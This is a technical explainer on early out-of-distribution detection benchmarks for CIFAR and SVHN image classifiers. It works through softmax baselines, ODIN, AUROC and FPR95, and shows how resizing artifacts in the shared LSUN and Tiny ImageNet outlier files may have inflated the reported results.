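# Dataset pairs and low-level image artifacts in early out-of-distribution detection benchmarks

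## The detection task and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers studying the task for image classifiers mostly used pairs of public datasets. They trained a classifier on one dataset of small images, usually CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. They then mixed test images from that dataset with images from another and measured how well a detector told the two apart. Images from the first dataset, including its test split, are in-distribution (ID) data, and images from anywhere else are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A dataset pair consists of one ID dataset and one OOD dataset.

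The OOD images in these pairs generally showed things the classifier had never learned. Many also differed from the training images in ways unrelated to their subject, such as noise left over from resizing, so a high test result could have more than one explanation.

### Why a classifier needs a detector

An ordinary image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the classes for CIFAR-10 as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on these classes has no "none of these" option, so for any image of the right size, including a photograph of a bicycle or a square of random noise, it returns ten probabilities that sum to one.

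The final step of the network, the softmax function, makes this worse. For an image x the network first computes a number f_i(x), called a logit, for each class i. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x))}$$

Because the exponential grows quickly, small changes in the logits can produce large changes in the probabilities. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class receives about 67%. If its logit rises to 4, it receives about 94%. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, since the common factor cancels. The top probability therefore measures how far the winning class leads the others, not how closely the image resembles the training data.

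Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and it assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They called such failures silent because the output contains no sign that anything is wrong. They warned that a medical diagnosis model could keep classifying difficult cases with high confidence when it should pass them to a human.

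### The maximum softmax probability

The same paper supplied the simplest remedy. Although the top probability is a poor guide to confidence when read on its own, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it tends to be lower for OOD images than for ID images that the network classifies correctly. They therefore used it directly as a detection score, the number by which a detector ranks each image:

$$S(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x)$$

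The detector accepts an image as ID if S(x) is above a chosen threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. With ten classes the score lies between 0.1 and 1. The method requires no retraining and no examples of OOD images, and it became the baseline for later detectors. One of these, ODIN (2017), adjusts the softmax and the input image to widen the gap between ID and OOD scores.

The paper also shaped how the field ran its tests. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The survey also says that earlier work on anomaly detection with deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, and that Hendrycks and Gimpel made evaluation easier by reusing existing datasets as outliers. Anyone could download two datasets and run a test, but the datasets' creators had not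 prepared them to match each other.

### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Plain accuracy is a poor measure for a detector. If nearly all test images are ID, a detector that accepts everything will be right nearly all the time. Accuracy also depends on where the threshold sits. Researchers mostly report two other figures, and a toy set of ten images is enough to compute both. Suppose a detector produces these scores, where higher means more likely to be ID:

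| Source of the images | Detection scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.95, 0.70, 0.52, 0.41, 0.30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. Five ID and five OOD images form 25 image pairs with one of each. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all five OOD images. Those at 0.93 and 0.88 each score higher than every OOD image except the one at 0.95, and the ID image at 0.60 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

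The metric is named after the area under a curve, which equals the score computed above. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of OOD images accepted (the false positive rate) as the threshold moves down from the top. Each of the five OOD images adds a strip one fifth wide to the area, and the strip's height is the share of ID images already accepted. The heights here are 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 4.2/5, or 0.84.

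FPR95 fixes the threshold instead. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, defines it as the probability that the detector mistakes an OOD image for an ID image when the true positive rate, the share of ID images accepted, is 95%. Lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting four would reach just 80%, so the threshold has to admit all five and can be no higher than 0.60. Two of the five OOD images, at 0.95 and 0.70, are also accepted, so FPR95 is 40%.

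AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If the lowest-scoring ID image had scored 0.40 instead of 0.60, AUROC would drop from 84% to 76%, while FPR95 would double to 80%, because FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images and AUROC averages over all of them. With real data, too, AUROC can be high while many outliers go undetected. When Liang and colleagues ran the softmax baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with patches cut from Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers, AUROC was 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so about a third of the outliers passed as ID.

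Papers differ on which group counts as "positive". Liang and colleagues use the ID images, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the OOD images in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a later benchmark suite. AUROC is the same either way, provided the sign of the score is also flipped, but the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) changes. With OOD images as positives, FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers, which in the toy set is three out of five, or 60%. Two FPR95 figures are comparable only if both papers made the same choice.

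The softmax score can be misleading in absolute terms and still useful for detection, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. On the MNIST noise test, where the average confidence on pure noise was 91%, Hendrycks and Gimpel still measured an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits scored even higher. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they reported 95% against photographs from SUN, a database of scenes, and 97% against Gaussian noise. A CIFAR-100 classifier reached 91% against the scenes but only 88% against the noise. It also gave the noise a higher average confidence (77% against 56%), though no person would confuse noise with a photograph, so how unfamiliar an image looks to people is evidently an unreliable guide to whether it will receive a low score.

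### The source datasets and their sizes

Three datasets served as training data. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in the ten classes listed above, of which 10,000 are test images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes that include bicycles, beds, castles and forests. Both are labelled subsets of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from Google Street View photographs. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues report original character heights from 9 to 403 pixels, with a median of 28. They resized every digit to 32×32 for the version in common use.

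The photographs that served as outliers were larger:

- LSUN is a collection of scene and object photographs with about a million images in each of its ten scene categories. Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *LSUN*, kept only pictures whose smaller side exceeded 256 pixels, and the *LSUN* release page states that they then resized that side to 256 and compressed the files as JPEGs at quality 75. OOD tests draw on its test set of 10,000 scene images.
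- iSUN is a set of 20,608 scene photographs from the SUN database, which Xu, Ehinger and colleagues (2015), in *TurkerGaze*, assembled to study where people look in a picture. SUN's collectors accepted only colour images of at least 200×200 pixels. Liang and colleagues used 8,925 of the iSUN images.
- Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of part of the ImageNet photograph collection, with 200 classes and, according to the *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*, images of 64×64 pixels.

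A CIFAR network expects 32×32 inputs, and an outlier left at its original size could be identified by its dimensions alone, so larger images had to be shrunk or cropped. Shrinking an LSUN scene from 256 pixels to 32 divides each side by eight, so each new pixel represents a block of 64 original pixels. For Tiny ImageNet, the block is only four pixels. Cropping out a 32×32 patch leaves its pixels unchanged but discards most of the scene, since the patch covers at most one sixty-fourth of an LSUN image and a quarter of a Tiny ImageNet image.

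Either operation leaves traces. Shrinking an image without first smoothing it can create false detail, known as aliasing, and a small patch of a large photograph may show only wall or sky. Hendrycks and Gimpel probably considered this step routine at the time, and covered it for their own vision experiments in one five-word sentence saying that they resized images when necessary.

### Semantic and covariate shift

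An outlier set can differ from the training set in two ways at once. Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no bicycle class, receives a picture of a bicycle. Covariate shift is a change in how the image looks without changing its class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that trains on daytime images and then operates at night. The brightness and contrast change, but a car still belongs to the same class. Changes in resolution, compression and drawing style are also covariate shifts.

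Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift in terms of an image X and its class C. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images P(X) changes while P(C|X), the probability of each class given the image, stays the same. Under semantic shift, P(C|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Keeping P(X) fixed under semantic shift is an idealisation, since adding photographs of a new class, such as bicycles, to a test set also changes which images appear in it. For dataset pairs, it is more practical to ask, as Zhang and colleagues do, whether an image's true class is on the classifier's list.

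Whether a detector should react to covariate shift depends on its purpose, and researchers have defined the task in different ways. In 2017, Liang and colleagues defined it as deciding which of two distributions an image came from, the one that supplied the training data or another. Under that definition, a detector can use any difference between the distributions, so one that separates them by resizing noise has solved the task. Zhang and colleagues define the task by class. In what they call the full-spectrum setting, a detector should accept a slightly corrupted or restyled image of a familiar class and flag only images of unfamiliar classes. Nearly all the methods they tested did significantly worse in this setting. Those experiments used ImageNet data, so they do not establish what happened on the CIFAR pairs, but they do suggest that detectors commonly react to changes in appearance.

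Early papers usually described their results as progress towards classifiers that recognise new kinds of input, which is closer to the class-based definition. The dataset pairs could not test that ability on its own. For example, a bedroom from shrunken LSUN belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is a semantic shift. The image has also been reduced eightfold in a way that no CIFAR-10 image was, which is a covariate shift. Both shifts are present in the OOD images and absent from the ID images, so they predict the same label. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about larger benchmarks, where networks trained on ImageNet have to flag scenes from the Places dataset and the two shifts occur together.

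AUROC also cannot show whether a detector relied on what the images depict or on their low-level properties. Suppose every outlier in a pair happened to be slightly noisier than every ID image. A program that measured only noise would score 100% without any information about bedrooms or frogs. A detector that did recognise new objects could score 100% too. To find out which difference a detector used on the early benchmarks, one has to examine the image files themselves or change one difference while holding the other fixed.

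## How the dataset pairs were built, 2017 to 2019

### From a baseline to a template

Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped that other researchers would use their tests, and listed "the designation of standard tasks and evaluation metrics" as a contribution separate from the softmax score. They tested their CIFAR classifiers on SUN scenes and Gaussian noise as outliers. They tested their MNIST digit classifier on handwritten characters (Omniglot), printed letters (notMNIST), black-and-white CIFAR-10 images, Gaussian noise and uniform noise. AUROC on the MNIST tests ranged from 85% for the printed letters to 99% for uniform noise.

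For text, Hendrycks and Gimpel took outliers from the same source as the training data in the same paper. They trained a classifier on posts about 15 of the 20 subjects in a newsgroup collection and used posts about the other five as outliers. AUROC was 75% on this test, and 92% and 95% on two similar tests with Reuters news stories. For images, they took outliers only from other datasets and from noise generators, and most later image papers did the same. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, described the paper's test-bed as "a template for all OOD work since".

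### ODIN's seven outlier sets

Liang and colleagues adopted this setting for ODIN and enlarged it. Each of their CIFAR classifiers faced seven outlier sets instead of two, and Liang and colleagues prepared them as follows:

- **Tiny ImageNet, cropped and resized.** From each of the 10,000 test images, they cut a random 32×32 patch for the cropped set. For the resized set they shrank the whole image to 32×32.
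- **LSUN, cropped and resized.** They applied the same two operations to the 10,000 test scenes.
- **iSUN.** They shrank all 8,925 images to 32×32 and made no cropped version.
- **Gaussian noise.** They generated 10,000 images by drawing every colour value of every pixel independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1. They then clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1.
- **Uniform noise.** They generated another 10,000 images by drawing every value independently and evenly between 0 and 1.

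Liang and colleagues describe how they prepared each set of photographs in about one sentence, without naming a resizing algorithm or mentioning the black frame that later researchers found in the cropped files.

### How ODIN scores an image

ODIN leaves the trained classifier as it is and changes two steps at test time. One is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

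$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Liang and colleagues mostly used T = 1000, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal. The small differences that remain can still put images in a different order than at T = 1, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order.

Suppose a three-class network produces logits of 5, 4 and 0 for one image and 3, 1 and 1 for another. At T = 1, their top probabilities are 73% and 79%, so the second image ranks as more familiar. At T = 1000, they are 33.40% and 33.38%, so the first image ranks higher. When T is large, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is 3 for the first image and 2 for the second.

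This reordering helps when ID images have logits like those of the first image, as Liang and colleagues found they tend to. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to that for "dog", while those for "car" and "truck" were far lower. For a patch from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was high and the others were close together.

The other step alters the image slightly before scoring it. If S(x;T) is the top probability, the altered image is

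$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. For each number, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the top probability. ODIN moves every number by the same small step ε in that direction and computes the score again. When ε is small, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so the step raises ID scores more and widens the gap between ID and outlier scores. They chose T and ε separately for each outlier set, using 1,000 images held out from that set.

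### The main results

The table gives FPR95 in percent for a 100-layer network of the DenseNet type. "Baseline" is the plain maximum softmax probability.

| Outlier set | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, ODIN | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.8 | 7.5 | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.7 | 69.4 | 17.6 |
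| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 3.8 | 83.3 | 44.0 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 6.3 | 84.8 | 49.5 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 0.2 |

The fall from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet is the main result in the paper's abstract, but the largest changes in the table are for noise with the CIFAR-100 classifier. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the real images, the baseline also accepted 95.4% of the Gaussian ones, so it did not separate the two at that threshold. ODIN accepted 0.2%, and its AUROC on the noise sets was at least 99.5% for both classifiers. Knowing that a detector rejects noise is useful, but these scores don't measure whether it recognises unfamiliar objects, because noise images contain no objects.

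The gains also depended on the network. With a Wide ResNet, another common design, trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet from 38.9% to 23.4%. The reduced rate was still more than five times the DenseNet's on the same images. AUROC rose only slightly, from 92.9% to 94.2%.

### How far the outliers lay from CIFAR-100

Liang and colleagues also measured how much each photographic set differed from CIFAR-100. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections through the similarity of their individual images. The similarity of images x and x′ is

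$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where the numerator is the sum of squared differences between their pixel values. The similarity is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets the scale, and Liang and colleagues derived it from the median distance between images in the two collections combined. For collections V and W, the squared discrepancy is the average similarity within V, plus the average within W, minus twice the average between them:

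$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(V,W) = \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(v,w)]$$

If both collections come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

Measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the cropped sets were much further from CIFAR-100 than the resized ones. The MMD was 0.41 for cropped Tiny ImageNet and 0.43 for cropped LSUN, against 0.088 for resized Tiny ImageNet, 0.12 for resized LSUN and 0.11 for iSUN. The cropped sets were also further away by a second measure, the energy distance. The smallest MMD in the paper, 0.057, was between 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and the remaining 20, which Liang and colleagues had split for a separate test.

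They suggested that a cropped image contains only local context, while a resized image keeps the overall layout of a photograph and so looks more like a CIFAR image. They also noticed that detection was harder when the distance was small. In the CIFAR-100 columns above, ODIN missed about 17% of the cropped images and 44% to 50% of the resized ones.

The explanation is plausible, but the measurement cannot confirm it, because this version of MMD works on raw pixel values and responds to anything that changes them, including a black frame. The link between distance and difficulty also does not hold in all of Liang and colleagues' results. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the DenseNet detector missed 8.7% of the cropped LSUN images and only 3.8% of the resized ones. They did not publish distances from CIFAR-10, but these are probably similar to the distances from CIFAR-100, because both datasets'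 images come from the same collection.

A small distance does not show that the resized files were free of processing faults either. The pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs depends mostly on their broad areas of light and dark. Faint noise between neighbouring pixels would probably change it very little, even if a neural network could easily detect that noise.

### How the files spread

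Liang and colleagues put their photographic outlier sets online with their code. A copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has download links for all five sets. By July 2024, users of the code-hosting site GitHub had made 102 copies of the official repository, according to Ecosyste.ms.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) was among the first papers to reuse the files. It added a second output to the classifier, a confidence value between 0 and 1, and used it as the detection score. During training, a low confidence value mixes the correct answer into the network's prediction but adds a penalty. The network therefore reduces its total error by keeping confidence low mainly on images it would otherwise misclassify.

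DeVries and Taylor trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the second of which Liang and colleagues had not used. They also pooled the five photographic sets into a single set of 48,925 pictures, called "All Images". They argued that this pooled test came closest to real use, where a detector needs a single threshold for every kind of outlier.

For a detector with fixed settings, the pooled FPR95 is the weighted average of the five separate figures, because the threshold depends only on the ID images. The pooled AUROC is also a weighted average. Pooling has a further effect on measures that choose the threshold using the outliers, such as the lowest achievable error rate. It also affects measures that depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, which DeVries and Taylor also reported. With a DenseNet trained on SVHN, the softmax baseline had an FPR95 of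 12.2% on All Images, and the separate figures ranged from 6.0% for resized LSUN to 28.3% for cropped LSUN. In the CIFAR-100 result, the cropped scenes were easier to detect than the resized ones, so neither version was harder in general.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took only the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN from ODIN's release. Their detector uses the network's internal features, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to the logits. If h(x) is the list of features for an image, μ_c their average over the training images of class c, and Σ a covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is

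$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, a distance that accounts for how much each feature normally varies. The full detector combines these scores from several layers.

Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. As outliers they used the two downloaded sets, plus SVHN for both CIFAR classifiers and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN classifier. Their detector beat ODIN on all nine pairs with both networks they tried. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on resized LSUN fell from 54.4% with ODIN to 9.1% with theirs. For a ResNet trained on SVHN, their detector's FPR95 was 0.1% on both downloaded sets. They also reported that features from early layers often separated the LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images better than the final features did. Early layers generally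 respond to edges and fine texture rather than to whole objects, so this result fits the idea that the resized files differed from the training images in low-level ways. It doesn't prove that idea, because new objects also bring new textures.

By 2019 the scores left almost no room for improvement. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, Yu and Aizawa (2019) trained a network's two classification outputs to disagree on unfamiliar images. They tested the method on the five photographic sets with two network designs and both CIFAR datasets. AUROC was at least 99.6% in all 20 tests, and FPR95 was below 2%. The method had an advantage over ODIN because its training used the test images themselves, as an unlabeled mix of ID and OOD. They also wrote that researchers considered the resized sets and iSUN more difficult because these contain full objects,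 which resembles Liang and colleagues' explanation of the distances.

### A different selection of outliers

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) returned to a broader mix of outlier sets, like that of the original baseline paper. They tested each CIFAR classifier on eight outlier sets and the SVHN classifier on nine, about twice as many as most earlier papers had used. Some sets contained noise or computer-generated blobs, while others contained textures, icons, photographed letters, or images from Places365, a large set of scene photographs. They also tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on CIFAR-10.

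They took some care to avoid class overlap. For the SVHN tests, they removed number icons from the icon collection, and digits and look-alike letters such as "O" and "l" from the photographed characters.

Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains the classifier to give nearly equal probabilities to every class on a large auxiliary set of outliers. For the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers, that set was 80 Million Tiny Images with the pictures that also appear in CIFAR removed. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, AUROC rose from 94.7% to 99.6% on Gaussian noise, from 89.1% to 97.6% on LSUN and from 87.9% to 93.3% on CIFAR-100, which had the lowest final score of the eight OOD test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues count the OOD images as positives, so their FPR95 figures are not comparable with ODIN's.

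Testing on many types of outliers revealed differences that a shorter list would have missed. For example, the softmax baseline reached only 79.9% AUROC on Rademacher noise, in which every value is −1 or 1 with equal probability. This was about 15 points lower than on Gaussian noise, although neither kind of noise contains anything recognisable.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reported two signs that networks can learn the wrong distinction between datasets. When they used noisy copies of images as the auxiliary outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. For text, they had to make the auxiliary data resemble the training data more closely, because otherwise the network might find "easy-to-learn cues" to which dataset a text came from. Such cues can weaken a detector when they appear in the outliers used for training, but in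 a test set they would raise its score.

The next table lists the pairs each paper used, leaving out MNIST and classifiers of larger images.

| Paper | ID datasets | OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes; Gaussian noise |
| Liang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, each cropped and resized; iSUN; Gaussian and uniform noise |
| DeVries and Taylor | CIFAR-10, SVHN | The same seven sets; All Images |
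| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | Resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN; SVHN for the CIFAR classifiers; CIFAR-10 for SVHN |
| Yu and Aizawa | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ODIN's five photographic sets |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian and Rademacher noise; blobs; textures; SVHN; Places365; LSUN; the other CIFAR dataset |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | SVHN | Gaussian and Bernoulli noise; blobs; icons; textures; Places365; LSUN; CIFAR-10; photographed letters |

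ODIN's datasets stayed in use after 2019. Mahmood and colleagues downloaded them for their 2020 paper and included the All Images pool. The documentation for pytorch-ood, a programming library for OOD detection, has an *ODIN* example that runs a ready-made CIFAR-100 version of the benchmark.

### The case for cross-dataset pairs

One sensible reason for building pairs this way was that nobody had to collect or label new images. A group with a trained CIFAR classifier could download five outlier sets, generate two more with a few lines of code, and compare its detector's results with published figures.

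The pairs also offered some variety. Liang and colleagues argued that the possible outliers are too numerous to train on. A detector therefore has to work on kinds of input its designers did not foresee, so it makes sense to test it on several. Their outlier sets included objects, indoor and outdoor scenes, and pure noise. But the five photographic sets were less varied than their number suggests, because they all came from cropping or shrinking images from only three collections.

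Groups that reused the files did so mainly for reproducibility. Mahmood and colleagues explained that downloading ODIN's images guaranteed the same random crops, which kept the comparison fair. Yu and Aizawa acknowledged a small overlap between the ID and OOD classes but kept the setting so that they could compare results. Sharing files removes one source of disagreement between papers, but any fault in the files affects every paper that uses them. High scores from several groups on the same files are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each group had prepared its own.

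High scores on resized LSUN could also be defended on formal grounds. Liang and colleagues defined the task only as telling whether an image came from the training distribution, P, or another distribution, Q. Under that definition, a high score is valid whatever property of the pixels produced it. But they also motivated their work by the need for classifiers to register uncertainty when shown "new kinds of inputs". High scores support that broader aim only to the extent that the two datasets in a pair differ in what their images show and in little else.

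## What shrinking and noise generation did to the images

Researchers who looked at the images in ODIN's outlier sets found grainy noise in the resized photographs, a known side effect of shrinking a picture carelessly.

### How shrinking creates false detail

To shrink a row of pixels eightfold, a program has to replace every eight pixels with one. The crudest method, usually called nearest-neighbour interpolation or subsampling, keeps one pixel of the eight. If the row alternates between 0 (black) and 1 (white), starting with black, then keeping pixels 1, 9, 17 and so on turns it solid black. Starting one pixel later turns it solid white. Averaging each group of eight gives 0.5, a mid-grey, which is how fine stripes look from a distance.

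Subsampling can also create patterns that the original image didn't have. Suppose the row is white with a black pixel at every ninth position. A program that keeps every eighth pixel reduces each stretch of 72 pixels to nine. The original stretch has eight evenly spaced black pixels, but only one of them is kept, so the result looks like a much coarser pattern. Averaging each block of eight pixels instead gives a nearly even light grey.

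Both errors are examples of aliasing. The finest stripes a row of pixels can hold are one pixel dark and one pixel light. After an eightfold reduction, such a pair covers 16 original pixels, so the small image cannot correctly represent a pattern that repeats more often than every 16 original pixels. Wronski (2021) explains in *Processing aware image filtering* that an ideal method would remove all detail finer than this limit before discarding pixels, and leave coarser detail unchanged. In practice, programs approximate this by blurring the image first.

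Photographs often contain fine texture such as grass, brickwork and hair. A subsampling program may pick a pixel from a bright blade of grass in one block and from a shadow in the next. Neighbouring pixels in the small image then differ sharply in brightness, so the grass looks speckled.

### Why bilinear interpolation may not help

Bilinear interpolation is a common alternative. In its basic form, it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the two-by-two group of original pixels around the corresponding position. This works well for enlarging a picture. In an eightfold reduction, however, each new pixel corresponds to an eight-by-eight block, and the formula averages only the four pixels at the block's centre, so the other 60 have no effect on the result.

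Stripes can therefore still disappear. The formula averages pixels 4 and 5 of a row, then 12 and 13, then 20 and 21, and so on. If pixels 4 and 5 are black, 6 and 7 white, 8 and 9 black, and so on, all the averaged pixels are black and the row again becomes solid black.

The remedy is to widen the averaging region in proportion to the reduction. A bilinear filter widened for an eightfold reduction covers a 16-by-16 block of 256 pixels and gives the central ones the most weight.

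A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each pixel's brightness is a local average plus random fine detail that is independent from one pixel to the next. If a method gives the original pixels weights w_k that add up to 1, the share of the detail's standard deviation that survives is

$$\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

With equal weights on n pixels, this is 1/√n. The table applies the formula to the eightfold reduction needed for LSUN images and the twofold reduction from Tiny ImageNet's 64×64 pixels.

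| Method | Pixels used, eightfold | Detail left as noise | Pixels used, twofold | Detail left as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Basic bilinear | 4 | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| Average of each block | 64 | 13% | 4 | 50% |
| Widened bilinear | 256 | 8% | 16 | 31% |

Fine detail in real photographs is partly correlated between neighbouring pixels, so averaging removes less of it than the table suggests. The comparison between the two reductions should still hold. Subsampling leaves about 12 times as much noise as the widened filter for LSUN, but only about three times as much for Tiny ImageNet. In a twofold reduction, basic bilinear interpolation also uses every pixel, because the two-by-two group it averages is the whole block.

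### Which libraries smooth before shrinking

Many programmers never see this choice because their image library has a default. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared common libraries by shrinking a picture of a circle from 128×128 to 16×16 pixels, also an eightfold reduction. PIL, a standard image library for Python, widened its filters to match the reduction and produced a smooth circle. OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not widen theirs by default, so their circles had visible aliasing and resembled plain subsampling. TensorFlow 2 had a smoothing setting, but it was off by default.

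Parmar and colleagues also shrank 300 photographs of faces, enlarged them again and measured how closely they matched the originals. PIL's versions matched better than PyTorch's at both reductions tested, eightfold and 64-fold. At 64-fold, PyTorch's fixed-width filter was not much better than subsampling. The researchers also mention an extreme consequence, the scaling attack. When a shrinking method ignores most of the original pixels, an attacker can alter the few it uses so that the small image shows a completely different picture.

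The comparison was about evaluating image generators, not detecting outliers, but it means that two researchers could both shrink LSUN with "bilinear" interpolation and get visibly different test sets. Naming the library is not enough to identify the resizing method either, since PIL also offers nearest-neighbour interpolation, which does no smoothing.

### What the released files look like

About three years after ODIN's release, Tack, Mo and colleagues (*CSI*, 2020) examined its resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files while testing a new detector. They reported that the images contained "artificial noises, produced by broken image operations" and printed two samples from each set. They thought the files looked visibly different from CIFAR photographs and warned that the sets could mislead anyone who used them as a test of difficult outliers. They also cited a Twitter post by Jaakko Lehtinen,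 a computer graphics researcher who had reported the problem earlier.

Two papers from the following year also report this noise. Cho, Seol and Lee (2021), in *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection*, printed samples of the released files beside Tack and colleagues' repaired versions. They attributed the noise to aliasing from subsampling and wrote that it made the pictures hard even for people to tell apart. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, described the outlier images in existing benchmarks as coarse and grainy but the CIFAR images as smooth. Cho and colleagues already knew of Tack and colleagues' finding, so their agreement is only weak further evidence. Yang and colleagues do not cite the finding and probably noticed the noise independently.

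A few printed samples cannot show how many of the 10,000 images in each set have the fault. But Liang and colleagues presumably processed each set with a single script. If so, the fault would affect every image to some degree and be most visible in those with a lot of fine texture. The same probably applies to iSUN, which they also shrank to 32×32, although Tack and colleagues' report covers only LSUN and Tiny ImageNet.

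Cropped images avoid resizing noise but have other peculiarities. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) reports that most of the cropped LSUN patches have uniform colour and texture and little structure. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) reports that every file in both cropped sets has a black frame.

### Which operation produced the noise

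Liang and colleagues called the operation only "downsampling", and the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms don't include a resizing method or script. Everything else known about it is inferred from the files.

Most of the evidence suggests that the images were shrunk by subsampling. Cho and colleagues say so, and Yang and colleagues concluded from their own examination that the existing benchmarks used nearest-neighbour interpolation. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) describes a test that shrank LSUN images with several PIL methods, and reports that the nearest-neighbour version was the most similar to ODIN's resized set. That remark appears in a discussion of detection scores, so it may refer to the scores and not to the pixels.

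For LSUN, appearance alone can't rule out basic bilinear interpolation, because Parmar and colleagues found that fixed-width filters and subsampling give similar results at an eightfold reduction. Tiny ImageNet is more informative because, at a twofold reduction, basic bilinear interpolation averages every pixel in the block and should leave noticeably less grain than subsampling. The noise that Tack and colleagues saw in the Tiny ImageNet files therefore fits subsampling better. However, the 64×64 images are themselves reduced versions of ImageNet photographs, so some of the grain could date from that earlier step.

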